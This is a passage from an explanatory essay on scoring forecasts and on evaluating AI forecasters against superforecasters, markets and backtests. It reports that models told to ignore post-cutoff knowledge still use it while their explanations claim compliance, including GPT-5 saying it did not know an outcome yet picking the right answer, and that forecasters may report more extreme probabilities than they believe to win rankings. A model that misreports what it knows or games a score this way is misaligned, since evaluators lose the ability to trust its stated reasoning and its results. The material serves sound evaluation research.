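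Suppose a test has equal numbers of toss-ups and events with a 5% chance. Anna correctly gives 50% for the toss-ups but says 0.1% for the 5% events. Ben gives the correct 5% for those events but says 60% for the toss-ups. On the questions each gets wrong, Anna's average Brier penalty is 0.0024 higher than if she had given the true probability, and Ben's is 0.01 higher, so Anna does better overall. Under the log score, the extra penalties are 0.148 for Anna and 0.020 for Ben, so Ben does much better. Anna's forecast is only 4.9 percentage points too low, which adds little to her Brier penalty, but the log score penalizes her heavily for making the events look fifty times less likely than they are.

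For yes-or-no questions, the Brier score is a sensible default. It never goes above 1, so one shock or one mistaken resolution can't ruin a record. The log score suits cases where the difference between 1% and 0.01% would change what somebody does and the agency trusts its resolutions. For counts, prices and dates, the CRPS is usually the better choice. Practice varies even on similar questions. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, while Metaculus uses the log score. Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting both scores, along with calibration. The agency should choose a rule before the outcomes arrive, so that nobody is tempted to pick the one that favours the forecaster they prefer.

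Published Brier scores also come on two scales. The original formula adds up the squared gaps for every possible outcome, so on a yes-or-no question it gives exactly double the figures used here. Ye and colleagues use this version on questions with several options and report that training improved their model's score from 0.731 to 0.626. Both scores should be compared with the 0.771 earned on that test by spreading the probability evenly over the options, not with the 0.25 that a 50% forecast earns on a yes-or-no question.

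### What a proper score leaves out

A forecaster who reads nothing and says 50% may be honest. Ye and colleagues distinguish two sources of loss. The information gap is the loss from not finding available evidence, and the reporting gap is the loss from stating a probability other than the one the gathered evidence supports. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, forecasters get the best expected score by closing the reporting gap, but the rule doesn't ensure that they look for evidence.

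If an hour of reading would move a forecaster's honest estimate from 50% to either 30% or 70%, with equal probability, it would improve their expected Brier score from 0.25 to 0.21. Whether that is worth the hour depends on what the forecaster gets for it. An agency could raise the stakes, and Savage agreed that this makes experts think harder. But most people don't value money in proportion to the amount, so an expert with a lot to lose who believes 90% may report something closer to 50%. Savage hoped that "small, or even purely symbolic" payments on top of a normal fee would be enough.

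Scoring rules also don't measure whether a question is relevant. A forecaster can get nearly perfect scores by answering questions whose answers are almost certain, such as whether an earthquake above magnitude 9.3 will strike this year.

When a test mixes easy and hard questions, differences in average Brier score depend mostly on the questions with probabilities near 50%. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 toss-ups and 50 events that each have a 5% chance. One forecaster knows how every rare event will turn out but says 50% for each toss-up, and averages 0.125. Another says 5% for every rare event but predicts the toss-ups well enough to score 0.15 on them instead of 0.25. This forecaster averages about 0.10, which is better because lower scores are better. Perfect foresight about events with a 1% chance improves the score by less than 0.01 per question, about as much as telling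 40% events from 60% events.

The simplest remedy is to report each group separately, next to its baseline. Many weather services also divide the improvement over the baseline by the largest possible improvement, which gives a skill score of 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for forecasts that score the same as the baseline. This makes different sets of questions easier to compare, but Gneiting and Raftery warn that such ratios are generally improper, even when the underlying score is proper. For the Brier score, the problem shrinks as the number of independent forecasts grows. Subtracting the baseline's score on the same questions avoids the problem, because nothing the forecaster reports can change the baseline's score.

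### What a mistake costs

Suppose an agency can spend $1 million on extra vaccine to prevent a $50 million loss if an outbreak comes. It should buy the vaccine whenever the chance of an outbreak is above 1/50, or 2%. If the true chance is 5% and its adviser says 1%, the agency doesn't buy the vaccine and faces an expected loss of $2.5 million. This error adds 0.0016 to the adviser's expected Brier score. If the true chance is 40% and the adviser says 55%, the error adds 0.0225, about fourteen times as much, even though the agency would buy the vaccine at either probability.

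Gneiting and Raftery explain that the Brier score gives equal weight to every probability threshold at which an agency might act, while the log score gives more weight to thresholds near 0% or 100%. An agency that knows its own threshold can do better with a rule built around it. Waghmare and Ziegel describe several such rules, including versions of the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) that concentrate on dangerous weather.

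Weighting the Brier score by the outcome can reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. Suppose an agency that fears missed outbreaks multiplies the score by ten whenever an outbreak happens. If a forecaster believes the probability of an outbreak is q and reports p, the expected penalty is 10q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest at p = 10q/(10q + 1 − q). A forecaster who believes 10% should now report about 53%. The agency avoids this problem if it sets each question's weight in advance and applies it whatever the outcome.

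### Prizes for coming first

Under a strictly proper scoring rule, forecasters maximize their expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. But if only first place wins a prize, a forecaster wants the best chance of beating everyone else, and reporting more extreme probabilities than they believe can improve that chance.

In an example from Paleka and colleagues, somebody secretly tosses a fair coin to choose between two biased coins, one landing heads two-thirds of the time and the other one-third. Forecasters must then predict a long run of flips of the chosen coin without seeing any results. The honest forecast is a 50% chance of heads on each flip, which earns an average log score of −0.69. A forecaster who says two-thirds every time earns −0.64 if the heads-heavy coin was chosen and −0.87 if it wasn't, for a worse expected score of about −0.75. But another forecaster will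 probably say one-third every time, and over a long enough run one of these two bold forecasters almost always finishes first, with the honest one second.

An election can serve as the hidden coin. In September 2024, many questions about American policy in 2025 depended on who would win the presidency. An honest forecaster would have averaged over both results, but one who wanted to finish first would have done better to assume a winner and answer every question accordingly. The winner of a 2022 contest admitted to a similar strategy: "I tried to deliberately structure my answers to maximize my probability of winning". This person also tried to avoid predictions that too many rivals shared.

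It is unclear whether language models gamble deliberately, and Paleka and colleagues doubt that current ones are consistent enough to do so. Even without intent, a company that tests thirty AI forecasters with different leanings on one year's questions and keeps the best will tend to keep one whose leaning happened to suit that year. Rewarding every forecaster in proportion to its score removes the incentive to gamble. To avoid picking a lucky gambler, the company should also test over several periods with different starting dates, so that no single election affects all the answers.

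### When the recorded outcome is wrong

Every proof so far assumes that the resolver gets the answer right. Suppose instead that a share e of outcomes is flipped at random, yes to no or no to yes. A recorded yes can then come from a true yes that survived or a true no that flipped, so its probability is

q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e = q(1 − 2e) + e.

Under a strictly proper rule, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability that the resolver will record the event. If the resolver's error rate is e = 5%, a forecaster who believes the event has a 0.1% chance should report about 5.1%. An official who read that number as the real risk would overestimate the risk about fifty-fold.

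The log score penalizes honesty much more heavily than the Brier score does in this situation. Reporting the true 0.1% worsens the expected Brier score by 0.0025 and the expected log score by 0.15. Paleka and colleagues also consider a test in which the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If 5% of outcomes are flipped, a forecaster who never reports less than about 9% or more than 91% gets a better average log score than one who always reports the truth.

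Error rates of this size occur in practice. FutureSearch estimated a rate of 4.9% for its automatic question system, and Paleka and colleagues cite 1% to 5% for another. Real mistakes aren't symmetric, though, and forecasts of unlikely events are distorted mainly when the resolver records a yes for something that didn't happen. If that occurs 0.5% of the time, the probability that earns the best expected score for a 0.1% event is about 0.6%, which is still six times too high.

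An agency that knows the rate e at which it records the wrong outcome can correct for it. It asks for the honest forecast p, converts it to p(1 − 2e) + e, and scores the converted number. Honest reporting then gives forecasters the best expected score again, provided e is right. The agency would have to estimate e by checking a sample of resolutions by hand, and for very small probabilities even a slight error in that estimate can be larger than the forecast itself.

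## Telling skill from luck

If the year's measles count reaches 4,000, the adviser's 60% forecast will beat the market's 33% by 0.29 on the Brier score. That wouldn't prove the adviser was more skilled, because whoever gives an event the higher probability always scores better when it happens. Even if 33% was exactly right in June, the adviser had a one-in-three chance of beating the market.

To find out which forecaster is better, the agency has to compare them over many questions, preferably the same ones. It subtracts one forecaster's score from the other's on each question and averages the differences.

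### How many questions it takes

Suppose every question is a toss-up. One forecaster always says 50%, which is right, and another always says 60%. When the answer is yes, the second forecaster scores 0.16 and the first scores 0.25, so the second does better by 0.09. When the answer is no, the second scores 0.36 and does worse by 0.11. On average the second forecaster does worse by only 0.01 per question, but the standard deviation of the difference is 0.1, ten times as large.

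The number of questions needed to detect such a gap is roughly

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × s / d)²,

where d is the true average difference and s is its standard deviation. The 1.96 limits false alarms, so that the test declares a winner between two equally good forecasters only 5% of the time. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a gap that really exists. Here the answer is (2.8 × 0.1/0.01)², or 784 questions. An agency that settles 50 independent questions a year would need almost 16 years. If the second forecaster were only five points off, the number would rise to 3,136.

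A gap of 0.01 is worth detecting because it represents roughly eight months of progress by leading AI models. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds report in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that the score of these models improved by 0.015 in about a year.

If two forecasters' average scores truly differ by about 0.01, a test with 100 questions would detect the difference only about 17% of the time. Small tests also exaggerate the differences they detect. With 100 questions, the measured gap has to reach about 0.02 to be statistically significant, so any test that correctly identifies the better forecaster will show at least twice the real difference.

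Giving forecasters different questions makes it much harder to tell skill from luck, because some questions are far more difficult than others. If each forecaster's scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, detecting a gap of 0.01 between their average scores takes about 9,800 questions each.

### One election, many questions

The figure of 784 assumes that every question is a separate piece of evidence. Questions about the same election aren't.

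Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, compared them with Polymarket's prices for 16 US Senate races on the day before the November 2026 election. In Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), the superforecasters averaged 0.086 and Polymarket 0.101, where lower is better. Alaska was still undecided, but the superforecasters led whichever way it went. About four-fifths of their lead came from Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Michigan, where they gave the Democrat a better chance than Polymarket did and the Democrat won. A modest national swing could have flipped all four races, and the superforecasters would then have trailed by more than 0.02 if the other twelve results had stayed the same. The comparison is fair, but because one national swing can decide several races, it is closer to one result than to sixteen independent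 ones.

If questions come in groups of m, and the score differences within a group have a correlation of ρ, the number of questions needed is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For groups of 20 with a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9, so the agency needs about 2,270 questions instead of 784. Writing more questions about the same event soon stops helping, because at that correlation a thousand questions about one election give about as much information as ten independent ones.

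An evaluator seldom knows ρ, but can allow for it with a method called the bootstrap. A computer draws questions at random from the test, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the average difference. It does this thousands of times to measure how much the average varies. When questions are related, the computer should draw whole groups, such as all the questions about one election. The test therefore needs questions from several elections or several separate periods. With only one group, every draw would be identical, and the evaluator couldn't tell how much luck affects the average.

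### The top of a long leaderboard

If 100 equally skilled forecasters are each graded on 100 independent questions, and luck has a standard deviation of 0.1 on each question, then it has a standard deviation of 0.01 in each forecaster's average. The best of the 100 will typically beat the group's average by about 0.025 through luck alone, a gap equal to more than a year and a half of AI progress.

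Forecasters differ in skill, so part of a leader's advantage is usually real. If skill varies across the field about as much as luck does, the best estimate of a forecaster's true lead over the average is half the observed lead.

The cleanest remedy is to pick the winner on one set of questions and measure its skill on another. An evaluator who can't do that can at least make the test stricter. Most evaluators report a p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference. If 500 entries were all exactly as good as a baseline, about 25 would appear to differ from it by chance at the usual 5% threshold. The strictest correction divides that threshold by the number of tests.

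The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the N p-values from smallest to largest, compares the kth one with 5% × k/N, and accepts every result up to the last one whose p-value is at or below its threshold. On average, no more than about 5% of the accepted results are false.

### ForecastBench

The best-known comparison of AI systems with superforecasters is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *ForecastBench*, describe how it releases new questions every two weeks about events that have not happened yet. There are two types:

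- Market questions come from Polymarket, Metaculus and two similar sites, and cover things like whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.
- Dataset questions come from templates and public data series. One might be whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%. Forecasters give a probability for each of up to eight dates, from seven days to ten years away.

In the first round, in July 2024, humans and AI models answered the same 200 questions, and the superforecasters beat the best model (p < 0.001).

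The superforecasters have not taken part since, and the newest AI systems share no questions with them, so comparing raw scores would mean comparing easy questions with hard ones. The institute therefore adjusts each score for difficulty. For market questions on its main leaderboard, it subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. The superforecasters scored 0.083 on their 57 settled market questions, and the price scored 0.100, so their adjusted score is −0.017. Dataset questions have no price, so the institute estimates their difficulty from how well other forecasters did on them. In its simulations, rankings by adjusted score correlated 0.91 with true skill, compared with 0.64 for rankings by raw Brier score. The adjustment clearly helps, but a comparison across two years also depends on a long chain of overlapping models.

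New systems join the main leaderboard only after 50 days, so that enough of their questions can settle. A preliminary board ranks them after about ten days, using only dataset questions. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary board. By mid-April, three of them had dropped below, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. We would expect this drop if some of them had reached the top partly by luck.

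At the start of 2026, Bastani and colleagues expected AI systems to catch up with the superforecasters in November, with a plausible range from January 2026 to November 2027. The Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* in July. The top system, from a company called Cassi AI, uses several language models to research and answer each question and another to combine their reasoning into a final forecast. The difference between Cassi's system and the superforecasters had a p-value of 0.41. For submissions from xAI and Google DeepMind, the p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16. On market questions alone, Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters.

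A p-value of 0.41 means that equally good forecasters would often show a gap this large, not that there is a 41% chance they are equal. A small test can easily produce a high p-value even when one forecaster is better. To demonstrate parity, an evaluator has to decide how small a gap is unimportant, say 0.01, and check that the whole margin of error falls within it. ForecastBench's results on market questions can't yet meet this standard, because the 95% range for the superforecasters' adjusted score, from −0.035 to −0.002, is already too wide.

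The human record is also smaller than it looks, because its 521 settled dataset results come from at most 110 questions, checked at several dates. The other 90 of the original 200 questions were market questions. The institute itself says that the evidence fits parity better than an AI lead, and that its statistical link to 2024 grows less reliable over time.

### Scoring against the market price

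The price on an active prediction market is often a harder baseline to beat than past frequencies. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million settled questions and contracts on four platforms. The collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were biased in some highly consequential areas.

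ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price along with each market question. Anyone can get a good score by copying the price, and some models nearly do. Good Judgment quotes the institute's finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Such a model might be useless to an agency that could look up the price itself.

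The fair measure for a forecaster who sees a price is how much the forecaster improves on it. If the price implies a probability of m, the true probability is q and the forecaster says m + a, the expected improvement in the Brier score is

2a(q − m) − a².

A forecaster who adjusts the market price in the right direction can still score worse than the price by overshooting. If the price is 60% and the forecaster says 70%, the forecast has a better expected score only if the true probability is above 65%. The largest possible expected gain over the price is (q − m)², where q is the true probability and m is the price, so fully correcting a ten-point error improves the expected score by only 0.01.

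*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applied this standard to 527 ForecastBench entries. After a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, 442 scored significantly worse than the market price and none scored significantly better.

The institute also runs its own models twice on the same questions, once with the price and once without. Dominus gives the results on the Brier Index, a scale on which guessing 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. The models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. They would have scored 70.9 by submitting the price unchanged, so on average their own reasoning lowered their scores.

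The headline count of 442 is somewhat harsh. Dominus describes these entries as scoring below the price given in their prompt, but the scores compare them with the price on the day forecasts were due. That later price was ten days newer and more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084. Even against the older price, 204 of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard, or 75%, did no better than copying it would have.

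Only two entries have results that come close to showing they can beat the price. Cassi's May 2026 system beat the newer price by 0.022 per question (p = 0.004), and the superforecasters beat it by 0.017 (p = 0.017). Neither result is significant after correcting for 527 tests. That correction may be too strict here, because the analysis used 2,000 bootstrap draws, which could not produce a p-value low enough for a single entry to pass on its own.

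Dominus argues that the superforecasters and Cassi should be judged without the correction, because other people had named them weeks earlier. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the human standard from the start. It is less convincing for Cassi, which the institute named because it topped the leaderboard, which was based on largely the same data.

Both leads are probably inflated. A forecaster would gain 0.017 on average by fully correcting a 13-point error in every price, but half of the market questions have prices within five points of 0% or 100%. Dominus also resampled questions one at a time instead of in related groups, which tends to make the margins of error too small.

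### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* appeared about a week after the institute's announcement. The company has an interest in the answer, since cheap AI forecasts that match its superforecasters' would threaten its business. But readers can check most of its objections without trusting the company.

The first is that AI systems keep improving while the human forecasts date from July 2024. The age of the forecasts matters mainly because the institute therefore has to compare scores on different questions. It would matter more if superforecasters had also improved since then, perhaps by using AI.

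Good Judgment also says the humans were held back because they had to forecast many questions in little time, mostly alone and with hardly any updating. It says each question got about eight forecasters, while even its smallest client projects use at least 16, who can discuss their reasons and revise their forecasts. This is probably the company's best point, since a client who hires a team of superforecasters may get better forecasts than those in the benchmark.

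However, the benchmark favors the humans in another way, because it uses the median of their forecasts, and a crowd's median is usually more accurate than a typical member. A reader of an earlier update objected that comparing this median with a single AI model was unfair to the model. That objection applies less to the July result, because Cassi's system uses a small group of models.

The remaining dispute is over whether AI systems add anything to market prices. Good Judgment cites a Financial Times test on US interest rate decisions since November 2024, in which an AI system did about as well as the market. The system wrote in its reasons that it had relied heavily on market trackers. Good Judgment adds that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. In its example, from September 2025, they held at 100% for a rate cut while the market was in the low 90s,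 and the cut came. But a market at 92% gets a Brier score of 0.0064 when it is right, so being certain barely improved the superforecasters' score that month. A single decision also can't show whether their certainty was justified.

A new round with superforecasters would settle more of this than further argument would. The institute promised one for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December. Good Judgment expects the new round to have the same flaws as the old one unless the design changes.

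### Bots against professionals

Metaculus runs a contest called FutureEval that avoids several of these problems because humans and AI systems, which it calls bots, answer the same new questions each season. It pays ten professionals with strong records, whom it calls Pros, to forecast alongside the bots.

Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* explains how the organisers chose a team of ten from the 173 bots in the spring 2026 contest. They ranked the bots on 198 questions that the Pros did not see, then compared the best ten with the Pros on 99 other questions. A bot that did well on the first set by luck was no more likely than the others to be lucky on the second. The organisers hid the Pros' forecasts so that the bots could not copy them, and gave less weight to some related questions when ranking the bots.

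The score for each question is 100 times the logarithm of a ratio, which is the probability the bots gave to what happened divided by the probability the Pros gave it. Zero means a tie, and a negative score means the Pros did better. The last column restates each average as a typical case.

| Season | Bots' average score | 95% range | If the Pros gave the outcome 70%, the bots gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
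| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 62.5% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 64.0% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 58.6% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 57.3% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 | 69.8% |

The improvement between mid-2025 and spring 2026 is about four times its standard error, so luck is very unlikely to explain it. Good Judgment's July post came out before the spring analysis, which was published in September, and relied on older Metaculus results in which the Pros led "by a large margin".

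The summer result, which Wilson published on 1 December, looks even closer to a tie. Its p-value is 0.935, against 0.247 for spring, but the spring test was one-sided. A two-sided test would give about 0.49 for spring. The summer scores were also noisier. The table's margin of error for summer, worked back from the p-value, is roughly six points, so the summer result is weaker evidence of parity than the spring one, despite the smaller gap. Wilson finds no significant change between the two seasons (p = 0.784).

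Neither contest was large enough to detect a small difference. If the true gap were 1.25 points and the scores varied as much as they did in spring, detecting it with 80% power would take about 1,650 questions, or nearly 17 seasons the size of spring's.

The Pros outscored the bots on 64% of the spring questions, but when the bots won, it was often by a larger margin, and the average scores were nearly level. A forecaster can win most questions by being slightly more confident than a rival. Someone who says 97% beats someone who says 95% every time the event happens, and loses by a larger margin on the rare occasions when it doesn't.

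Individual rankings look better for the humans. Nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot in spring. In summer, the Pros held the top four places and six of the top ten. These rankings are less reliable than the team result because, as Metaculus points out, comparing more individuals leaves more room for luck. Still, they suggest that a single bot may be a little worse than a single Pro. The best bot alone scored −4.5 against the Pro team in spring, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding more bots eventually lowered the score, and a team of all 274 bots in the summer contest scored −12.1.

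In the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest, bots and people compete in the same rankings. A bot from the company Preseen came third in spring 2026. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August, with the summer Cup still running, bots held first place and five of the top ten places. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, calls such standings "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions". They are weaker evidence of skill than the team comparisons because first place in a large field depends partly on luck.

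### Where AI forecasters stand

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best human forecasters on ordinary questions that settle within weeks or months. Both ForecastBench and FutureEval support this, although ForecastBench relies on old human forecasts for its many questions, and FutureEval has fresh human forecasts on exactly the questions the bots answer but covers few of them. Combining FutureEval's spring and summer results, with more weight on the more precise one, puts the bots about one point behind the Pros, with a range from four points behind to two points ahead. An agency that doesn't care about differences of less than five points could reasonably treat the two groups as equal.

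Alexander (2026) goes a little further in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writing that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions. "Equal" is well supported, but the case for "beat" rests mostly on rankings in which the margins of error overlap. Alexander also puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind the specialised systems, and expects the general models to match top humans by the end of 2026.

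These results apply to the best systems, which usually combine several models. Most ForecastBench entries did worse than the market price, so an agency shouldn't assume that any AI forecaster it buys is as good as a superforecaster. It could easily check its measles adviser by recording the market price, where one exists, each time the adviser gives a forecast. A few hundred questions on different subjects would be enough to tell whether the adviser was much worse than the price, but it would take thousands to tell whether it was slightly better.

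## Testing on past events instead of waiting

Telling two good forecasters apart can take thousands of questions, and at the pace of a contest like FutureEval that means waiting for years. A backtest avoids the wait by asking about events that are already over. Suppose that in December 2026 the agency has a new version of its measles adviser and wants to know whether it beats the old one. It could do this:

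1. Choose a past date, say 1 June 2026.
2. Choose questions that somebody could have asked then and that have since settled, such as whether the CDC would count at least 2,400 cases by 6 August. (It counted 2,465.)
3. Use a language model whose training ended before June, and limit its search tool to web pages as they stood on 1 June.
4. Ask for probabilities and score them at once.

Testing an adviser on several hundred questions this way takes hours. But the scores are meaningful only if no information from after 1 June reaches the adviser. Such information can get in by many routes, all of which researchers call leakage.

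FutureSearch's *Backtesting with LLMs* compares language models with statistical models and human traders. Analysts can easily backtest a statistical model that uses only a table of past prices, because it contains no information about later events. Nobody backtests human traders, because they can't forget how events such as the Brexit vote turned out, and language models have the same problem.

### Answers the model already knows

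A model trained on news from 2025 may "forecast" the 2024 election by recalling the result. The easiest remedy is to instruct it not to use later information. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on nine models with about 470 Metaculus questions. Some questions had settled before any of the models finished training, and the rest settled after all of them had. The models did better on the older questions, and telling them to use only knowledge from before 2023 closed 48% of that gap.

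Reading the models' explanations doesn't reveal the problem. When asked to reason step by step, models trained for long reasoning kept to the cutoff in 98.8% of their explanations. Yet their remaining gap in Brier score was larger than the other models' (0.097 against 0.067).

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, found the same thing with financial facts. They told GPT-5 that it was 31 December 2020 and asked it to predict Intel's closing share price for January 2021 from four options. It answered that it did not know the outcome, but picked $55.51, the correct price. Across the whole test, giving GPT-5 a past date reduced how often it claimed to know the outcome from 39% of answers to 1%, while its accuracy fell only from 76% to 75%.

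Even a faint memory of the outcome is enough to distort a score. Suppose a forecast made without that memory would have a Brier score of b, and memory moves the forecast a fraction w of the way towards the true outcome. The error is multiplied by 1 − w, so the score becomes (1 − w)²b. For example, a forecaster who would have said 40% without the memory, for something that happened, would have scored 0.36. If memory pulls the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the score falls by three-quarters, to 0.09.

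Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, measured the effect of leaked outcomes by training two copies of a model on extra text. The text was the same for both, except that one copy's news-style documents stated how forecasting questions had come out. One such document per question improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and sixteen improved it by about 0.04.

Zhang and Stadie prove that a drop in a model's scores after its training cutoff doesn't establish leakage, because the model also has fresher background knowledge about the months around the cutoff, which can produce the same pattern. They tested five leading models using only questions that had settled after each model's cutoff, so that no answer could have been in the training data, and four still appeared to leak. Some of the gap that Li and colleagues found may therefore come from legitimate background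 knowledge. Li and colleagues did compare two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training covered that period, did better, scoring 0.136 against 0.204 for GPT-5.1, whose training stopped in September. That is good evidence of leakage, but DeepSeek also had a few more months of legitimate background.

A fake-date test can also check whether a model follows a cutoff. In *Fake Date Tests*, a working paper from Russia's central bank, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) gave models real American figures for interest rates, growth and inflation and asked for a forecast one year ahead. They used two versions of the prompt with the same figures, one with the true date, such as 15 November 2008, and one with the date given as February 2030. Both included an instruction to use no knowledge from after November 2005. A model that followed this instruction should give the same forecasts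 for both versions.

All three models failed, most clearly around the 2008 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic. They mostly interpreted the figures as the start of a recession when the date given was 2008, but focused more on inflation when it was 2030. The test is easy to run, but failing it doesn't prove that a model used the outcome, because some of the explanations drew on events from 2006 to 2008 that any forecaster in November 2008 would have known. Passing doesn't prove that a model didn't use the outcome either. The clearest leak was in a variant with no three-year gap, where Qwen3 justified an inflation forecast dated August 2008 by citing the collapse in oil prices the following winter.

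### When did training end?

If instructions can't make a model forget, the agency has to ask only about events that happened after the model's training ended. Developers usually publish a cutoff date, but mainly to warn users that the model may be out of date. That date may apply only to the first and largest stage of training, with later stages adding newer material.

Paleka and colleagues give an example from a version of GPT-4o released in August 2024, with a stated cutoff of October 2023. When asked when President Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, it failed to identify a meeting. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They acknowledge that it might have guessed, since newspapers in October had discussed a November visit.

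The safest cutoff is the model's release date, because the developer can't have trained it on anything later. Even then, a company's standing instructions to its chatbot can contain newer facts. The instructions for Claude's app reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, although the model's knowledge stopped in November 2024.

Using a model's release date as the cutoff for test questions discards good questions. Qian and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B's knowledge of financial facts ended in mid-2021, two and a half years before its stated cutoff. GPT-5's knowledge ended just where its developer said. Qian and colleagues recommend measuring where a model's knowledge ends, using dated facts from the field in question, and leaving a margin. In its own tests, FutureSearch has never seen later updates leak news into a model.

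With any of these rules, the usable period is short. FutureSearch says a few months is doable with current models, but going back a year or more means using an older and much weaker model. Questions from the same few months also tend to involve the same elections and crises.

### Searching the web as it was

A good forecaster reads a lot, but when it is tested on past events, the web pages it needs have changed since the forecast date. Most search engines let users limit results to pages from before a given date. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) audits how well this works.

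| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Settled questions checked | 393 | 389 |
| At least one page had major later information | 71% | 81% |
| At least one page gave the answer | 41% | 55% |

In the same audit, a model forecasting from leak-free Google pages had a Brier score of 0.24, barely better than saying 50% every time. With pages that leaked badly, it scored 0.10, which would make it seem an outstanding forecaster to someone who saw only that score.

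Pages leak information about later events because websites edit them without changing the date, put new headlines beside old articles, or give the wrong date. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) reports a case involving the search engine Brave. An AI agent working as if it were 30 January 2026 searched for favourites in the Olympic women's downhill. Brave returned a fan wiki page dated 9 January that listed all three medallists from the race on 8 February.

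Published figures can also be revised later. Enron restated its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and many databases no longer show the numbers investors saw at the time. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a system with four layers of protection against leaks, including a date limit on its data tools, but warns that this still doesn't guarantee the original values.

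The order of search results can reveal later events even when every page really dates from before the cutoff, because today's rankings reflect what has since become important. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020 and got results about American politics, a link that few people would have made before the attack on the Capitol in 2021. A search for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018 prominently returned the city's virology institute. A forecaster tested on a 2018 question about risks in Wuhan would get a strong hint from that result, and no filter on the pages would help. The remedy is a simple search that only matches and counts words, or one built on a language model from before the test period, though either may find worse material.

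A second AI can check what the search returns. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, split each forecaster's explanation into single claims, look up when each became public, and build the final forecast only from claims that were public by the forecast date. They tested this on questions that had settled after the models' training ended, so any leak had to come from the search. With a date filter alone, 17% to 18.5% of the reasoning, weighted by its influence on the forecast, rested on later information. The checks cut this to between 3% and 4%. On older questions, the checks worsened the Brier score by at most 0.015, presumably in part because they removed leaked answers.

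Small leaks still add up. In *OracleProto* (2026), 1.37% of the search results that passed date limits and an AI filter still stated a later fact. If such leaks were independent, a forecaster that read 50 results would see at least one about half the time. Filtering also biases the test by removing articles that were misleading in June and corrected in August, so the forecaster never has to deal with the misleading version.

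Saving the pages beforehand is more reliable. When FutureSearch writes a question, its agents collect and save 10,000 to 20,000 web pages about it, and forecasters later search only that collection. Its set of 1,500 questions needed about 15 million pages. Nobody can do this for a question they think of later, though archives of dated news fill part of the gap.

### Questions that give themselves away

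A backtest that uses only questions that have already settled can give away their answers. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She died in 2022, so a backtest run in 2025 could include the question. But a yes could not have settled until 2026, when she would have turned 100, so a forecaster who knows that the test is taking place in 2025 can work out that the answer is no. Paleka and colleagues, who give this example, found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one real test set had settled early in this way, and that at least 10% of those in another were trivial for anyone who knew that they had settled by August 2024.

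The measles agency could easily make the same mistake. In early December, the questions on whether 2026 will bring at least 4,000 or 5,000 cases are practically settled, while the one on 10,000 is still open. If the agency tests its adviser only on the settled questions, every answer is yes, so an adviser that always exaggerates would do very well. The agency can prevent this by including a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by now. For these questions, that means waiting until the year's count is complete.

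Questions written afterwards from news reports have a different bias, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One such question asked whether a body would turn up in a bin on one block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have asked beforehand. Paleka and colleagues estimate by eye that over 90% of the dataset it came from was too specific in this way. Weak classifiers, simple programs that pick up on patterns in the wording, got more than 80% of its yes-or-no questions right, even though the dataset's builders had added altered questions with the opposite answer.

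The opposite error is to leave out questions that a forecaster could have faced at the time. A company that closes in early 2025 gets little news coverage afterwards, so an automatic question generator is unlikely to produce a question about its revenue that autumn. A forecaster working in 2024 would have had to allow for the possibility that this revenue would be zero.

### Models that stop at a date

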